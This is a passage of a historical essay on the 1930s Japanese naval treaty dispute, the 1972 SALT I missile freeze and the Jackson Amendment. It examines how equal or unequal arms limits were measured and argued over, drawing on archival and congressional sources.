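| All auxiliary vessels, as a share of American tonnage | 70% | 69.75% |
| Heavy cruisers, as a share of American tonnage | 70% | about 60%, but 72.2% in 1935 |
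| Submarines | 78,000 tons | 52,700 tons, equal to the United States |

The cruiser figure was higher in 1935 because the United States agreed to finish its last heavy cruisers late. Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff, compared the offer to a pie crust without the filling. Even the delegation's chief naval adviser, who supported arms limitation, opposed the offer. The Emperor had urged Prime Minister Hamaguchi to conclude a treaty quickly. Hamaguchi overruled the navy, and Japan signed on 22 April 1930. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the navy then claimed that the signing violated the Emperor's right of supreme command over the armed forces. An assassin shot Hamaguchi that November, and he died after months of suffering.

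The Supreme Military Council, the Emperor's senior military advisers, had already told him on 23 July 1930 that the navy opposed continuing the London treaty after it expired in 1936. Ōsumi, navy minister from 1933, pushed the leading supporters of the treaties into early retirement.

### The common upper limit

When the three powers held preliminary talks in London in October 1934, Japan no longer asked for 70 percent. According to Papers Past's *Naval Talks in London*, it wanted a "common upper limit", a single tonnage ceiling under which each country could choose its own mix of ships, along with drastic limits on "offensive" types. In a telegram in the U.S. State Department's files, the Japanese foreign minister, Hirota Kōki, also suggested that no power should increase its total tonnage after 1 January 1937. The powers would have been equal in principle, but the freeze would have preserved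 any inequality that existed on that date. That inequality would have been smaller than 5:3 if the United States had not yet built up to its own limits.

The United States objected, in a 1936 statement to the Senate that ibiblio reprints, that a common limit would turn the 5-5-3 ratio into either 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. At the Washington battleship ceilings, 3-3-3 would have cut the American and British limits from 525,000 tons each to 315,000, and 5-5-5 would have raised Japan's by 210,000 tons. The United States also argued in the statement that equal navies would make Japan's superior, because the powers differed in their needs and vulnerability. Japan could keep its whole fleet close to home, while the other two had to protect interests in several oceans.

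Hirota's answer was that he wanted to eventually reduce every navy to what it needed to protect its own coast, so that no fleet could threaten another country. But no country could then have opposed Japan by sea in China or the rest of East Asia, where it was expanding. The United States considered the ability to defend its interests there part of its security, and Japan saw that ability as the threat.

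Japan gave formal notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington Treaty on 31 December 1936. Its basic policy, according to *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, was to end the ratio system and to abolish "aggressive" warships or limit them as strictly as possible. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would. According to Papers Past, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied that the United States stood for equality of security rather than equality of armaments.

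The second London conference opened on 9 December 1935. On 7 January 1936, officials in Washington wanted their delegation to find out whether Japan would agree on anything else if it did not get the common upper limit. The Japanese delegation walked out on 15 January.

### How much the ratio explains

Saitō Makoto, a retired admiral who was prime minister in 1933, traced the navy's troubles to Katō Kanji's hostility to Katō Tomosaburō's policy at the Washington Conference. The men who ended the treaty were Katō Kanji's followers. They gave the ratio as their reason, but other things had also changed by 1934.

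The Japanese army began to seize Manchuria in September 1931, but the navy had declared its opposition to renewing the London treaty more than a year earlier, so the seizure can't have caused that opposition. American officials also treated the two matters separately. A telegram of late 1934 in the U.S. State Department's files acknowledges that Japan had a legal right to end the naval treaty, and states that its illegal act had been to break the Nine-Power Treaty on China. Manchuria probably had more effect on the reply Japan received, because Washington and London could hardly reward an expanding power with a larger navy. The army's success also gave the navy a reason to compete for public favour, as the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew (1934), reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*.

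Grew also described a government that could barely control its armed forces, with constant rumours of plots to kill ministers. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after 1930 and set out to regain it from mid-1933. Domestic politics explains why nobody stopped Kanji's faction, but the faction had formed around its grievance over the ratio.

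A more generous ratio might have weakened the faction in 1921, when the government would have had something to show for its restraint. It probably would not have helped later. In the mid-1920s a navy committee already recommended that Japan claim parity at the next conference and settle for 80 percent, though the navy kept its demand at 70. By the late 1920s Kanji himself thought 70 too low. When Japan got 69.75 percent overall in 1930, the opposition grew, partly because the agreement did not give the navy the heavy cruisers and submarines it cared about most.

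The actual naval balance is harder to reconcile with the claim that the ratio endangered Japan. The figures below cover different types of ship, so they do not form a single trend.

| Year | Ships counted | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Battleships and battlecruisers kept under the treaty | 57% |
| 1927 | Auxiliary vessels, built and authorised | a little over 70% |
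| 1930 | Auxiliary vessels, on Kanji's figures | 74% |
| 1930 | Heavy cruisers, on Kanji's figures | above 80% |
| 1935 | Heavy cruisers, under the London treaty | 72.2% |

The United States outnumbered Japan 5:3 in battleships, but in nearly every other type of warship Japan did much better than that ratio. Congress paid for few auxiliary vessels in the 1920s. In 1925 the head of the US Navy asked for new heavy cruisers, but Congress authorised eight and funded only two. For several years after 1930, the United States did not build up to its treaty ceilings. Grew noted that Japanese newspapers were insisting that the country could not defend itself without parity while boasting that its navy could already beat the American one. If the newspapers believed the boast, they wanted parity for status rather than defence.

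The same figures can also be read in a way that makes the navy's worry more reasonable. The United States could add ships up to its ceilings whenever it chose, and Japan could not legally keep pace. Grew believed that Japanese policy assumed the Americans would never build that far. That assumption was failing by 1934, when Congress authorised construction up to the treaty limits. The ratio had been easy for Japan to live with while the United States was not building up its fleet, but that fleet was now about to grow towards the size the treaties allowed.

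Grew wrongly expected American building to bring Japan back to negotiations. He thought Japan could not afford a race, since the army and navy already took about 47 percent of the budget and the national debt was close to a year's national income. By the mid-1930s, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, governments had come to see deficit spending, even on warships, as a way to restore growth, so the budget was a weaker argument for limits than it had been in 1921. Takahashi, back as finance minister, still opposed larger naval budgets, and rebellious soldiers murdered him on 26 February 1936. Japan went on to build the *Yamato* class in secret, the most powerful battleships in the world when they entered service in the early 1940s. By ending the treaty, Japan had also ended Article XIX's ban on new American fortifications in Guam and the Philippines.

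## The SALT I freeze of unequal missile forces

In 1972 the American and Soviet governments agreed to stop adding missile launchers, rather than setting a ratio as the Washington powers had. The Soviet Union had more launchers then, so it kept about 2,360 to America's 1,710.

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement on the same day as the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country's missile defences to two sites with 100 interceptors each. The ABM Treaty had no end date, but the Interim Agreement's freeze was to last five years while the two governments negotiated a fuller limit on offensive weapons. The commentary in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) calls the freeze essentially a "holding action".

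### The terms

Article I barred both countries from starting to build fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. An agreed statement, printed with the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), let each side finish launchers already under active construction, which only the Soviet Union had. Unlike Hughes's half-built battleships, these silos counted in full and could be completed.

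The freeze covered only fixed launchers, so it left out those that move by road or rail. The American delegation wanted to ban mobile launchers and the Soviet delegation refused, so the Americans declared on their own that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

Article II dealt with heavy missiles, which in practice meant the SS-9, the only Soviet missile that might combine enough power and accuracy to destroy American silos. Neither side could convert a launcher for a light or older missile into one for a modern heavy missile. This limited the Soviet Union to the 313 heavy launchers it had finished or was building, a figure given in the House debate (Congressional Record, 1972). The two sides also agreed not to enlarge any silo by more than 10 to 15 percent. They never agreed on how big a missile had to be to count as heavy. The American delegation declared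 that it would count any missile significantly larger in volume than the largest light one in service, the Soviet SS-11.

Article III limited each side's submarine missile launchers and modern missile submarines to the number in service or under construction at signing. A protocol let each side exceed that number, up to a fixed maximum, if it dismantled an older launcher for each one it added. The dismantled launchers could be land-based types deployed before 1964 or launchers on older submarines.

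Article IV let both sides modernise and replace their missiles within these limits. In its letter submitting the agreement to Nixon, the State Department (1972) pointed out that the United States could therefore keep converting its silos for Minuteman III and its submarines for Poseidon. Both missiles carried MIRVs.

Under Articles V and VI, each side would verify the other's compliance with satellites and similar means, neither would interfere with the other's monitoring, and a joint commission would handle questions about compliance. In Article VII the two governments promised to keep negotiating and agreed that the interim terms would not prejudice those of a later treaty. Article VIII set the five-year term and allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice. The agreement took effect on 3 October 1972, after Congress had approved it and attached Senator Jackson's demand for equality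 in a future treaty.

### Where the numbers come from

The text contains figures for submarines but none for land-based launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 | American count, outside the text |
| Submarine launchers, in service and under construction | 656 | 740 | Protocol |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,358 | Sum of the two rows above |
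| Most submarine launchers after exchanges | 710 | 950 | Protocol |
| Most modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 | Protocol |

The State Department's letter gave the American total as 1,054 land-based launchers, with none under construction, and the Soviet total only as "estimated to be about 1,618". American intelligence had reached the Soviet number by counting silos. CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972) listed 1,527 launchers in service on 1 October 1972 and 91 still under construction, which together make 1,618.

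The Soviet Union had therefore promised only not to start new launchers on land, without agreeing to stay below any particular number. A launcher that American satellites had missed would have been legal if work on it had begun before the cutoff. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, tried to close this gap with a warning. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) quotes him telling reporters in June 1972 that a significant challenge to the numbers, as the Americans understood them, would threaten the whole basis of the new relationship with Moscow.

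The Soviet Union could go from 740 submarine launchers to its maximum of 950 only by giving up older launchers, so people who add the 950 to the 1,618 on land and get 2,568 are counting some launchers twice. The increase of 210 nearly matches the 209 older land-based Soviet launchers the CIA counted. The United States could go from 656 to 710, an increase of 54, which is the number of old Titan missiles it could retire. The maximums seem to have come from what each side had available to trade in. Both totals stayed fixed, but each side could move some of its force to sea, where it was harder to destroy.

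Calling this a freeze also depends on counting unfinished submarines as existing strength. In October 1972 the Soviet Union had 27 modern missile submarines in service, the type NATO called the Y-class. Each had 16 launchers, for a total of 432 missiles, while the agreement allowed 62 submarines and 950 missiles. The American *Special SALT Briefing Notes* of May 1972 conceded that the terms "obviously" let the Soviets build up to a numerical lead at sea.

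### The administration's defence

The notes compared the agreement with what was expected without one. The United States had no plans for more land-based missiles. Its next submarine, later named Trident, was due in the 1980s and could not arrive before 1978 even if Congress paid to speed it up. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year, which would have given it 80 to 85 modern boats carrying more than 1,000 missiles within five years. According to Van Cleave, officials also projected another 1,000 Soviet land-based launchers over five years.

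The administration also had little prospect of better terms. The notes record that the Soviet side had rejected reductions to common numerical levels, mainly because of the American lead in warheads. Even Van Cleave, who wanted the Senate to understand how bad the deal was, said that the Soviet Union had shown no interest in equal levels since the talks began. Moscow was interested in missile defence. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* records Kissinger saying in March 1973 that the United States had obtained the freeze only because it had an active ABM programme to bargain with.

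At the same meeting he described the bargain as a Soviet lead in quantity in return for an American lead in quality. The quality lay mostly in weapons that the agreement did not limit. The minutes give this picture of the balance:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers allowed | 1,710 | 2,359 |
| Heavy bombers | 550 | 140 |
| Launchers and bombers together | about 2,260 | about 2,500 |
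| Throw-weight of land-based missiles | about 2 million pounds | four times as much |
| MIRVs | in service | not yet tested |

Counting bombers reduces the American deficit from about 650 to about 240, or to about 350 without the 110 American bombers in storage. Bomber counts varied with what people included. The briefing notes gave about 450 American B-52s against about 190 Soviet heavy bombers, but the CIA's similar Soviet figure of 195 included 50 tankers, aircraft that refuel others. Without the tankers, the figure is about 145, close to the 140 in the minutes.

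Warheads mattered more than bombers. Besides the planned doubling of Minuteman warheads, the notes listed further options that the freeze did not restrict. Putting MIRVs on the remaining Minuteman missiles would add nearly 1,000 warheads, and accepting a shorter range for submarine missiles would allow another 1,500 to 2,000. Gerald Ford gave the same justification in his memoir, excerpted in the Ford Library's *The Vladivostok Summit Meeting on Arms Control*. He wrote that the Soviets had more missiles, but the Americans had more bombers and had put MIRVs on almost half their missiles.

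The Soviet government, for its part, argued that the numbers left out British and French missile submarines and American submarine bases overseas. In a unilateral statement it accepted that the United States and its allies could together have up to 50 modern submarines with 800 launchers, and claimed the right to add boats of its own if the allies went beyond that. It also said that its higher submarine limit only partly compensated for the imbalance in where the two fleets were based. With the allies included, the Soviet baseline of 740 launchers was lower than the 800 on the other side. The American delegation twice rejected the argument.

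So each government thought the other owed it compensation. The asymmetries offset each other, as they had at the Washington naval conference, but there Katō Tomosaburō had Japan's compensation written into the treaty as Article XIX. The American compensation in 1972 was a lead in weapons that both sides remained free to build.

### Which side the freeze restrained

The United States had 1,710 launchers, and its limit was also 1,710. By the administration's account, it could not compete in numbers before 1978, and the freeze was to expire in October 1977. American restraint on launchers (N − L) was therefore zero.

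Van Cleave objected that this assumed the United States would not respond to a Soviet build-up, although Nixon had suggested that he would spend an additional $15 billion a year without the agreements. That money could have bought warheads or missile defences, which the treaty and freeze together may well have restrained. It probably would not have bought many launchers in time to matter here.

The Soviet figure depends on the projection. The table below applies three assumptions to the Soviet limit of 2,358. It excludes the roughly 30 launchers on older nuclear submarines.

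| Assumption about what the Soviet Union would have done by 1977 | N | Restraint, N − L |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more land-based launchers and at least 1,000 missiles on modern submarines (the officials' projections) | at least 3,618 | at least 1,260 |
| No more on land, and 66 to 69 modern submarines with 16 launchers each (Van Cleave's projection) | 2,674 to 2,722 | 316 to 364 |
| The same number of submarines, but the 209 oldest land-based launchers retired and every boat after the 31st carrying 12 launchers | 2,325 to 2,361 | about zero |

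The assumptions in the last row come from the CIA's estimate. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had 27 Y-class boats in service and four more nearly ready. It had also launched a longer type of boat with 12 launchers and a missile of much greater range, and the CIA expected most later boats to be of this type. The CIA also saw signs that the Soviets were already closing some of their oldest missile sites, possibly because the agreement let them exchange those launchers for new ones at sea.

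I think the true figure is well below the one in the first row. The CIA judged that the big land-based programmes of the 1960s had "run their course", and deployment of the SS-9 had stopped in 1970, two years before the freeze. Even the briefing notes included the remark that "perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers". But Van Cleave cited press reports that put the Soviet total on land at about 1,450 in May 1971, so it had grown by almost 170 in the year before the signing, not far short of the officials' 200. The CIA was also writing after the signing, so the freeze may already have influenced the plans it was describing. Still, the evidence fits a freeze that held back between zero and a few hundred launchers better than one that held back more than a thousand.

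On any of these assumptions, the freeze took no launchers from the side that had fewer. The Soviet Union, which already had more, was the side still building in 1972. Had it finished building and the United States been about to start, the same limits of 1,710 and 2,358 would have restrained only the Americans, and the administration's argument would have failed. The gap between two frozen numbers is therefore a poor guide to which side conceded more.

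### The critics' case

Critics argued that the American lead in warheads was temporary and the Soviet lead in missiles was not. The briefing notes anticipated the charge that the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs while the Americans could not catch up in the number of missiles. Article I prevented the United States from adding silos, but nothing in the agreement prevented the Soviet Union from developing MIRVs, so only the difficulty of the engineering protected the American lead.

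A missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads once its owner knows how to build MIRVs, so the technology was more useful to the side with the bigger missiles. James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, told Nixon in March 1973 that with American technology the Soviets could in theory put 20 warheads on each SS-9 and six on each SS-11, about 12,000 in all. He thought they would more likely choose fewer, more powerful warheads, with 12 on each large missile and three on each small one.

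The CIA's launcher counts show what that likelier choice would mean. The Soviet Union had 313 large launchers and 1,030 small ones, finished or under construction, leaving aside the oldest types and a few solid-fuel missiles. With twelve warheads on each large missile and three on each small one, it would have about 6,850 warheads. The United States would have 3,000, with three on each of its 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet conversion from single warheads would therefore turn an American lead on land of more than two to one into a deficit of more than two to one, without either side adding a launcher. These totals exclude submarines, where the American lead was safer.

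Van Cleave thought the freeze would not even slow the conversion. At the Senate hearing, Jackson suggested to him that replacing the SS-9s and SS-11s with new missiles might take up almost all of Soviet missile production, and Van Cleave agreed. Fitting new missiles into all 313 heavy silos in five years would mean about 60 a year, somewhat faster than the Soviets had deployed the SS-9. If the Soviets meant to spend those years improving missiles they already had, they gave up very little by agreeing not to build new silos.

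The freeze also ruled out some American responses. In October 1970 Jackson asked Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, what the United States could do if the Soviets made their missiles more dangerous without adding any. Smith answered that it could harden its silos, deploy up to 250 large missiles or move its missiles to sea. By 1972, Jackson complained, the United States had given up the large missiles and the move to sea, and had discouraged mobile launchers in a unilateral statement. Van Cleave agreed that the Minuteman force could no longer be defended against better Soviet missiles.

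His remaining objection was political. He argued that if Congress approved an unequal balance, rather than merely tolerating one, other countries would read the vote as American acceptance of an inferior position. Kissinger came close to agreeing in March 1973, when he said that the next agreement could not contain serious inequalities in numbers, if only because other countries would notice them and assume the United States was inferior.

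The administration's best answer was the cap on heavy missiles. American agencies disagreed about how accurate the SS-9 was, but the CIA estimated that the Soviets would need several times as many SS-9s, with their existing capabilities, to seriously threaten the Minuteman force. Article II prohibited that increase. The Soviets would have to threaten Minuteman with better missiles instead, which would take longer, and the freeze would expire in the meantime.

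### Soviet MIRVs after 1974

In the summer of 1972, officials expected SALT I to do more than limit the number of launchers. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told senators that the limit on the size of the Soviet force would probably slow or interrupt the growth of its capability. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, said that the agreement had slowed the momentum of Soviet missile deployment.

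Laird's claim, which was about deployment, is easier to defend than Foster's prediction. Schlesinger, who was skeptical of Soviet restraint, told Nixon in March 1973 that the agreements had slowed the expansion of the Soviet force. Foster's prediction held up poorly. By that month the Soviets were testing three new land-based missiles, two of which had first flown after the signing. They had not yet tested a MIRV, and Schlesinger estimated that deployment would take about two and a half years from a first test, and probably longer, which meant late 1975 at the earliest. According to the Heritage Foundation, the Soviet Union began deploying the first of four new land-based missiles in 1974, and three of the four had MIRVs.

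The Soviet SS-19, which replaced the SS-11, was more than 60 percent larger in volume. By the definition the American delegation announced in Moscow, it was a heavy missile, and Article II would have barred it from SS-11 silos. But the Soviets had never accepted that definition. They had rejected an American proposal to define heavy missiles by a fixed volume and had said that both sides knew what "heavy" meant. The agreed limit on enlarging silos did not stop them from putting a much bigger missile into a silo of nearly the same size. The American government later classified the SS-19 as the heaviest of the light missiles.

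Heritage published this account in May 1979 to argue against SALT II, and it picked the predictions that had proved least accurate. Its evidence is about new missiles in existing silos, which Article IV allowed, so it doesn't show that the launcher freeze failed. But the critics' main prediction was that the Soviets would make these permitted replacements, and the Soviets did so within two years.

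How much this damages the administration's case depends on the period considered. Schlesinger did not expect the Soviets to have a large force of missiles with MIRVs until the early 1980s, several years after the freeze was due to end. On his forecast, the American lead would probably last until 1977, which was long enough to balance a five-year agreement but not a permanent one. The Soviet negotiators seem to have understood this, because in the first round of the new talks they proposed making the Interim Agreement permanent.

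By March 1973 Nixon's own officials were repeating much of what the critics had said. Schlesinger told them that the Soviets could overcome the American advantage in about ten years. Secretary of State William Rogers said that if the United States let the Soviets keep their lead in throw-weight, it would always have to stay ahead in technology. Vice President Spiro Agnew doubted that it could. Elliot Richardson, by then Secretary of Defense, called the existing arrangement "asymmetrical parity", with each side keeping its own advantages, and said there was no way to move from it to a more equal outcome over time.

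## The Jackson Amendment and the meanings of equality

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State who distrusted détente with the Soviet Union, thought the 1972 freeze was a bad bargain. He could not defeat it because almost every senator was willing to accept it for five years, so he tried to restrict what the next agreement could contain.

### What Congress enacted

The State Department had recommended that both houses approve the freeze by joint resolution. Unlike a treaty, a joint resolution needs only a simple majority, and senators could add to its text. The Congressional Record (1972) for 14 September quotes the main parts of Jackson's amendment. According to one clause, American "supreme national interests" could be in jeopardy if no fuller agreement followed within five years and American deterrent forces became vulnerable as a result. According to another, the success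 of arms agreements depended on a vigorous programme of weapons research and modernisation.

The clause on equality "urges and requests" the President to seek a future treaty under which American limits on "intercontinental strategic forces" would not be "inferior" to Soviet ones. It protects only the United States, so a treaty that gave the Soviet Union the lower limits would satisfy it. It also compares limits rather than forces, so the two sides could hold very different arsenals under the same ceiling, and it leaves open how high that ceiling should be.

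The President was free to ignore the request. Senator Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, argued that the amendment would close off options if it was binding and was meaningless if it was not. But a treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators could defeat it. The President could see from the amendment, in advance, how some of them might judge his treaty.

The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*). According to Voteview, it then passed the amended resolution by 88 to 2, and the House accepted the Senate's text by 308 to 4 on 25 September. The resolution became Public Law 92-448 five days later. The law's opening passage endorses parts of a declaration that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in Moscow, including their recognition of each other's security interests "based on the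 principle of equality" (U.S. Congress, 1972). Congress had therefore endorsed equality in two senses, since equal security interests need not mean equal numbers of weapons.

The 56 senators did not all mean the same thing by their votes. The White House supported the amendment, but its press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, said on 9 August that it did not endorse Jackson's view that the text kept nuclear forces in Europe out of future talks. Charles Percy, a Republican from Illinois, would have preferred wording that called for overall equality, but he found the text open enough to interpretation to support it. William Saxbe, a Republican from Ohio, voted for it reluctantly after White House representatives assured him that it would not materially affect the negotiations. Percy and Saxbe were the only senators who voted for Jackson's amendment after backing Muskie's alternative, which left open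 how to measure equality.

The administration also had more than one idea of equality. A Baltimore Sun editorial, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) for 11 August, pointed out that the administration accepted numerical equality in the Senate while a Pentagon spokesman recommended "technological superiority". Jackson had argued that technology could not substitute for numbers in a permanent treaty.

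### Jackson's changing definition

Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security research institute, collected Jackson's statements in *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). On 3 August 1972 Jackson asked what was wrong with both countries having the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. On 11 and 14 August he said that equality meant equal numbers of launchers, taking throw-weight into account. On 7 September he said that the forces to be equal were land-based missiles, submarine missiles and intercontinental bombers.

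The two sides' forces under the freeze compare very differently depending on the measure. Counting bombers as well as missile launchers cuts the Soviet lead from about 650 to about 240. The American position looks much worse by throw-weight, since Soviet land-based missiles could carry about four times as much in total. Equal numbers of those missiles would still have left the Soviet Union with about 2.6 times the American throw-weight, because its missiles could carry that much more on average. To equalise throw-weight without changing the missiles, the Soviet Union would have had to give up all but about 400 of its 1,618 land-based launchers while the United States kept all 1,054. Jackson did not ask for that. But his statements do not specify how many launchers should compensate for a given difference in throw-weight, so "taking account" of it could mean almost anything from ignoring it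 to demanding that the Soviet Union cut its land-based launchers by three quarters.

The statements are consistent if Jackson wanted the United States to be no worse off on any of these measures. Muskie described Jackson's position roughly that way, saying he believed overall equality might one day require rough equality in land-based missiles, submarine missiles, bombers and throw-weight. But the United States had about four times as many heavy bombers as the Soviet Union, and the amendment did not require it to give up that lead. A treaty that removed every Soviet advantage and kept the American ones would have been consistent with the amendment's text.

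Krepon thinks the vagueness was useful to Jackson, because few senators could object to a request not to accept inferiority, and Jackson could later judge whether a treaty had met his standard. Others used the amendment in the same way. In a 1979 film, the American Security Council, a lobby for stronger defence, acknowledged that SALT II set equal ceilings but claimed that it fell short of the "Jackson Equality Amendment". A transcript is in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979).

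### The dispute over the word "intercontinental"

On 14 September Jackson's opponents tried three times to change or replace his clause on equality, and the Senate rejected each attempt. A substitute from J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, called for overall equality and lost by 38 to 48. A proposal from Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, to delete the word "intercontinental" lost by 38 to 51. Muskie's version lost by 35 to 55.

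Symington said he would vote for Jackson's amendment if that one word came out. Jacob Javits of New York made the same offer, provided that Jackson also accepted a small change to the clause on research, and Jackson accepted that change. Symington and Javits both accepted equality, but they wanted it to cover all the nuclear forces that could reach the other country.

The United States had nuclear-armed fighters at bases in Europe and the Far East, and on some of its 14 main aircraft carriers. Symington said that these aircraft could reach Moscow with at most one refuelling. He recalled a base commander telling him that each of his pilots knew a city in the possible enemy's country better from the air than Symington knew his home town. The Soviet Union had no aircraft carriers. Symington argued that a treaty that ignored these forces would give the United States superiority, and that Moscow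 would never sign it. He said that if the word stayed in, there was "no chance whatever" of a meaningful second agreement.

Jackson replied that the number of aircraft in Europe that could survive a Soviet strike and then hit Soviet targets was "perhaps a few tens". Most of the American warheads abroad were mines, artillery shells and air-defence weapons. The aircraft were there to defend allies, so he thought limits on them belonged in talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which could also cover the Soviet medium-range missiles and bombers that threatened Western Europe. He added that the United States could lose its overseas bases, as it had already lost those in France and Libya, and would then be left with inferior forces at home.

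Jackson's argument about survival is the weakest part of this reply. Symington asked whether Minuteman missiles should also drop out of the count if the Soviet SS-9 could destroy them, and Jackson himself worried that it could. If vulnerable weapons do not count, the ability to strike first also improves a side's position on paper before anyone fires. The points about allies and bases are stronger, because a treaty lasts for years and the United States would have accepted a lower limit on missiles at home in return for aircraft that another government could send away.

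The choice of words also affected the argument. William Van Cleave, the former adviser to the American delegation, told Jackson's subcommittee in July that American officials had adopted the Soviet term "forward based" for weapons that could also be called short-range or medium-range, in testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *International Negotiation* (1973). He thought the term had let Moscow redefine the subject of the talks in its own favour. Short-range and medium-range weapons do not belong in an agreement on intercontinental forces, but the term "forward based" classifies them by their location near the Soviet border, which makes them a matter of Soviet security.

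### Three kinds of equality applied to the 1972 forces

Jackson wanted equal numbers, while Soviet negotiators appealed to equal security, which meant adjusting the numbers for geography, American aircraft based near the Soviet Union and the forces of American allies. Kissinger had defended the 1972 agreement on the basis of offsetting asymmetries, with an American lead in quality making up for a Soviet lead in quantity.

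A standard of equal security would have produced submarine limits close to those of 1972. In a statement of June 1972, Kissinger said that because of geography and bases the Soviet Union needed three submarines for every two American ones to keep the same number on station. The freeze allowed the Soviet Union 62 modern submarines and the United States 44. At that ratio, 62 Soviet submarines were equivalent to about 41 American ones, so by the administration's estimate the Soviet Union could keep slightly fewer on station than the United States.

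Counting allied forces also narrows the overall gap. Britain had four missile submarines and France was building five, which Fulbright said would bring the Western submarine total to 50. With 16 missiles each, the nine allied submarines add 144 launchers, raising the Western total of launchers and heavy bombers from about 2,260 to about 2,400, against about 2,500 for the Soviet Union. France's 36 Mirage bombers reduce the remaining gap to about 60.

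The result then depends on how many American aircraft abroad are counted. Counting Jackson's "few tens" would leave the two sides roughly level. Fulbright noted that the 14 carriers had 45 to 90 aircraft each, or 630 to 1,260 in all, and that many of these aircraft could deliver a nuclear weapon to Russia. Counting even a quarter of the lower figure would put the West about 100 ahead.

But the Soviet Union applied its principle of equal security unevenly, adding British submarines to the American total without adding its own missiles aimed at Britain to the Soviet total. Jackson said that the balance in such medium-range weapons favoured the Soviet Union by an overwhelming margin. If the security of allies matters, those weapons should be counted, and the Soviet Union may again be ahead. Equal security also has the weakness that Hughes saw in claims of need in 1921, which is that every government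 can find another threat to justify a higher limit.

Offsetting one kind of advantage with another requires an exchange rate between them. Symington cited an administration projection that by 1977 the United States would have 10,000 warheads and the Soviet Union 4,000. The American lead of 6,000 warheads would have to make up for a Soviet lead of about 650 missile launchers, or roughly nine warheads for each launcher. Nobody could show that nine was the right number, which depended on how powerful and accurate the warheads were, how many would survive an attack, and whether the government cared more about fighting a war or about how the balance looked to other countries.

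The balance between the American lead in MIRVs and the Soviet lead in throw-weight was also unstable, because the Soviets could learn to build MIRVs and would still have more throw-weight. A treaty could preserve that balance only if it also limited MIRVs, which the 1972 agreement did not.

Counting launchers and bombers avoids the exchange rate but still involves a similar judgement, because it counts a small Minuteman, a huge SS-9 and a B-52 bomber as one unit each and leaves out a fighter in West Germany. Jackson's measure looks more objective than the others mainly because its definitions contain this judgement, much as the rule for counting half-built ships contained the American view of the naval balance in 1921.

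### The case for equal numbers and the case against

Jackson's best argument was that the United States could reasonably accept a Soviet lead in launchers during a five-year freeze, while it had other advantages. A permanent treaty would keep that lead in law after those advantages had gone. Senator Lawton Chiles, a Democrat from Florida, similarly told the Senate that inferiority was an unacceptable basis for a permanent relationship. He also pointed out that the United States had not added strategic missile launchers since the late 1960s, which he took as evidence that it was willing to accept equality.

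Equal limits are also easier to defend in public. Senator Clifford Hansen, a Republican from Wyoming, said that equality was the only formula an ordinary citizen would readily consider, and that the Senate had just approved equal limits on missile defences by 88 to 2. A senator can explain in one sentence why both sides have the same number, but to explain why the Soviet Union is allowed several hundred more launchers, he needs the number of American warheads, the range of Soviet submarines and a forecast of Soviet engineering, some of which may be secret.

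A fixed rule might also have strengthened American negotiators. Van Cleave complained that American positions in SALT I had changed rapidly while Soviet negotiators repeated their principles, and that American officials found it hard to keep saying no. If Congress had already ruled out lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union, the negotiators could say that a treaty containing them would never pass. Robert Dole, a Republican from Kansas, made this argument for the amendment.

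Dole also invoked the naval treaties, saying that Japan had come to regard its lower ratio as a one-sided attempt to contain it. He concluded that agreements need equality and political support on both sides. His chronology was loose, since he claimed that Japan had stopped observing the London limits in 1932. But the comparison fits in a way he may not have intended, because the United States was now demanding equal limits, as Japan had in the 1930s, when Washington replied that equal navies would not give equal security.

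That old American reply is close to the best argument against Jackson. Equal numbers of unlike weapons do not produce equal power. Two countries with 2,400 launchers and bombers each could differ by a factor of four in land-based throw-weight and by a factor of more than two in warheads, as the two superpowers did with roughly similar totals in 1972. An equal total could satisfy the public without solving the military problem. Jackson seems to have known this, since he referred to throw-weight, but his amendment did not mention it.

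Fulbright doubted that numbers mattered above a certain point. He cited an estimate by Robert McNamara, the former Secretary of Defense, that 200 to 400 megatons delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy 72 to 76 percent of its industry. Going from 400 to 1,600 megatons would raise the share only to 77 percent, though it would increase the deaths by about half. Both countries were heading for about 4,000 megatons. On these figures, a few hundred extra Soviet launchers would not change what either side could do to the other, so the requirement was a sufficient force rather than an equal one.

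Sam Ervin of North Carolina objected that this assumed the weapons would survive, and reminded the Senate how much of the American navy a surprise attack had destroyed at Pearl Harbor. Fulbright answered that nobody responsible thought the Soviets could destroy 40 submarines at once when they did not even know where the submarines were. His answer seems right for 1972, and it considerably weakens the military case for equal numbers. It does less to weaken the political case, because Kissinger himself believed other governments would notice an unequal treaty whatever its military effect.

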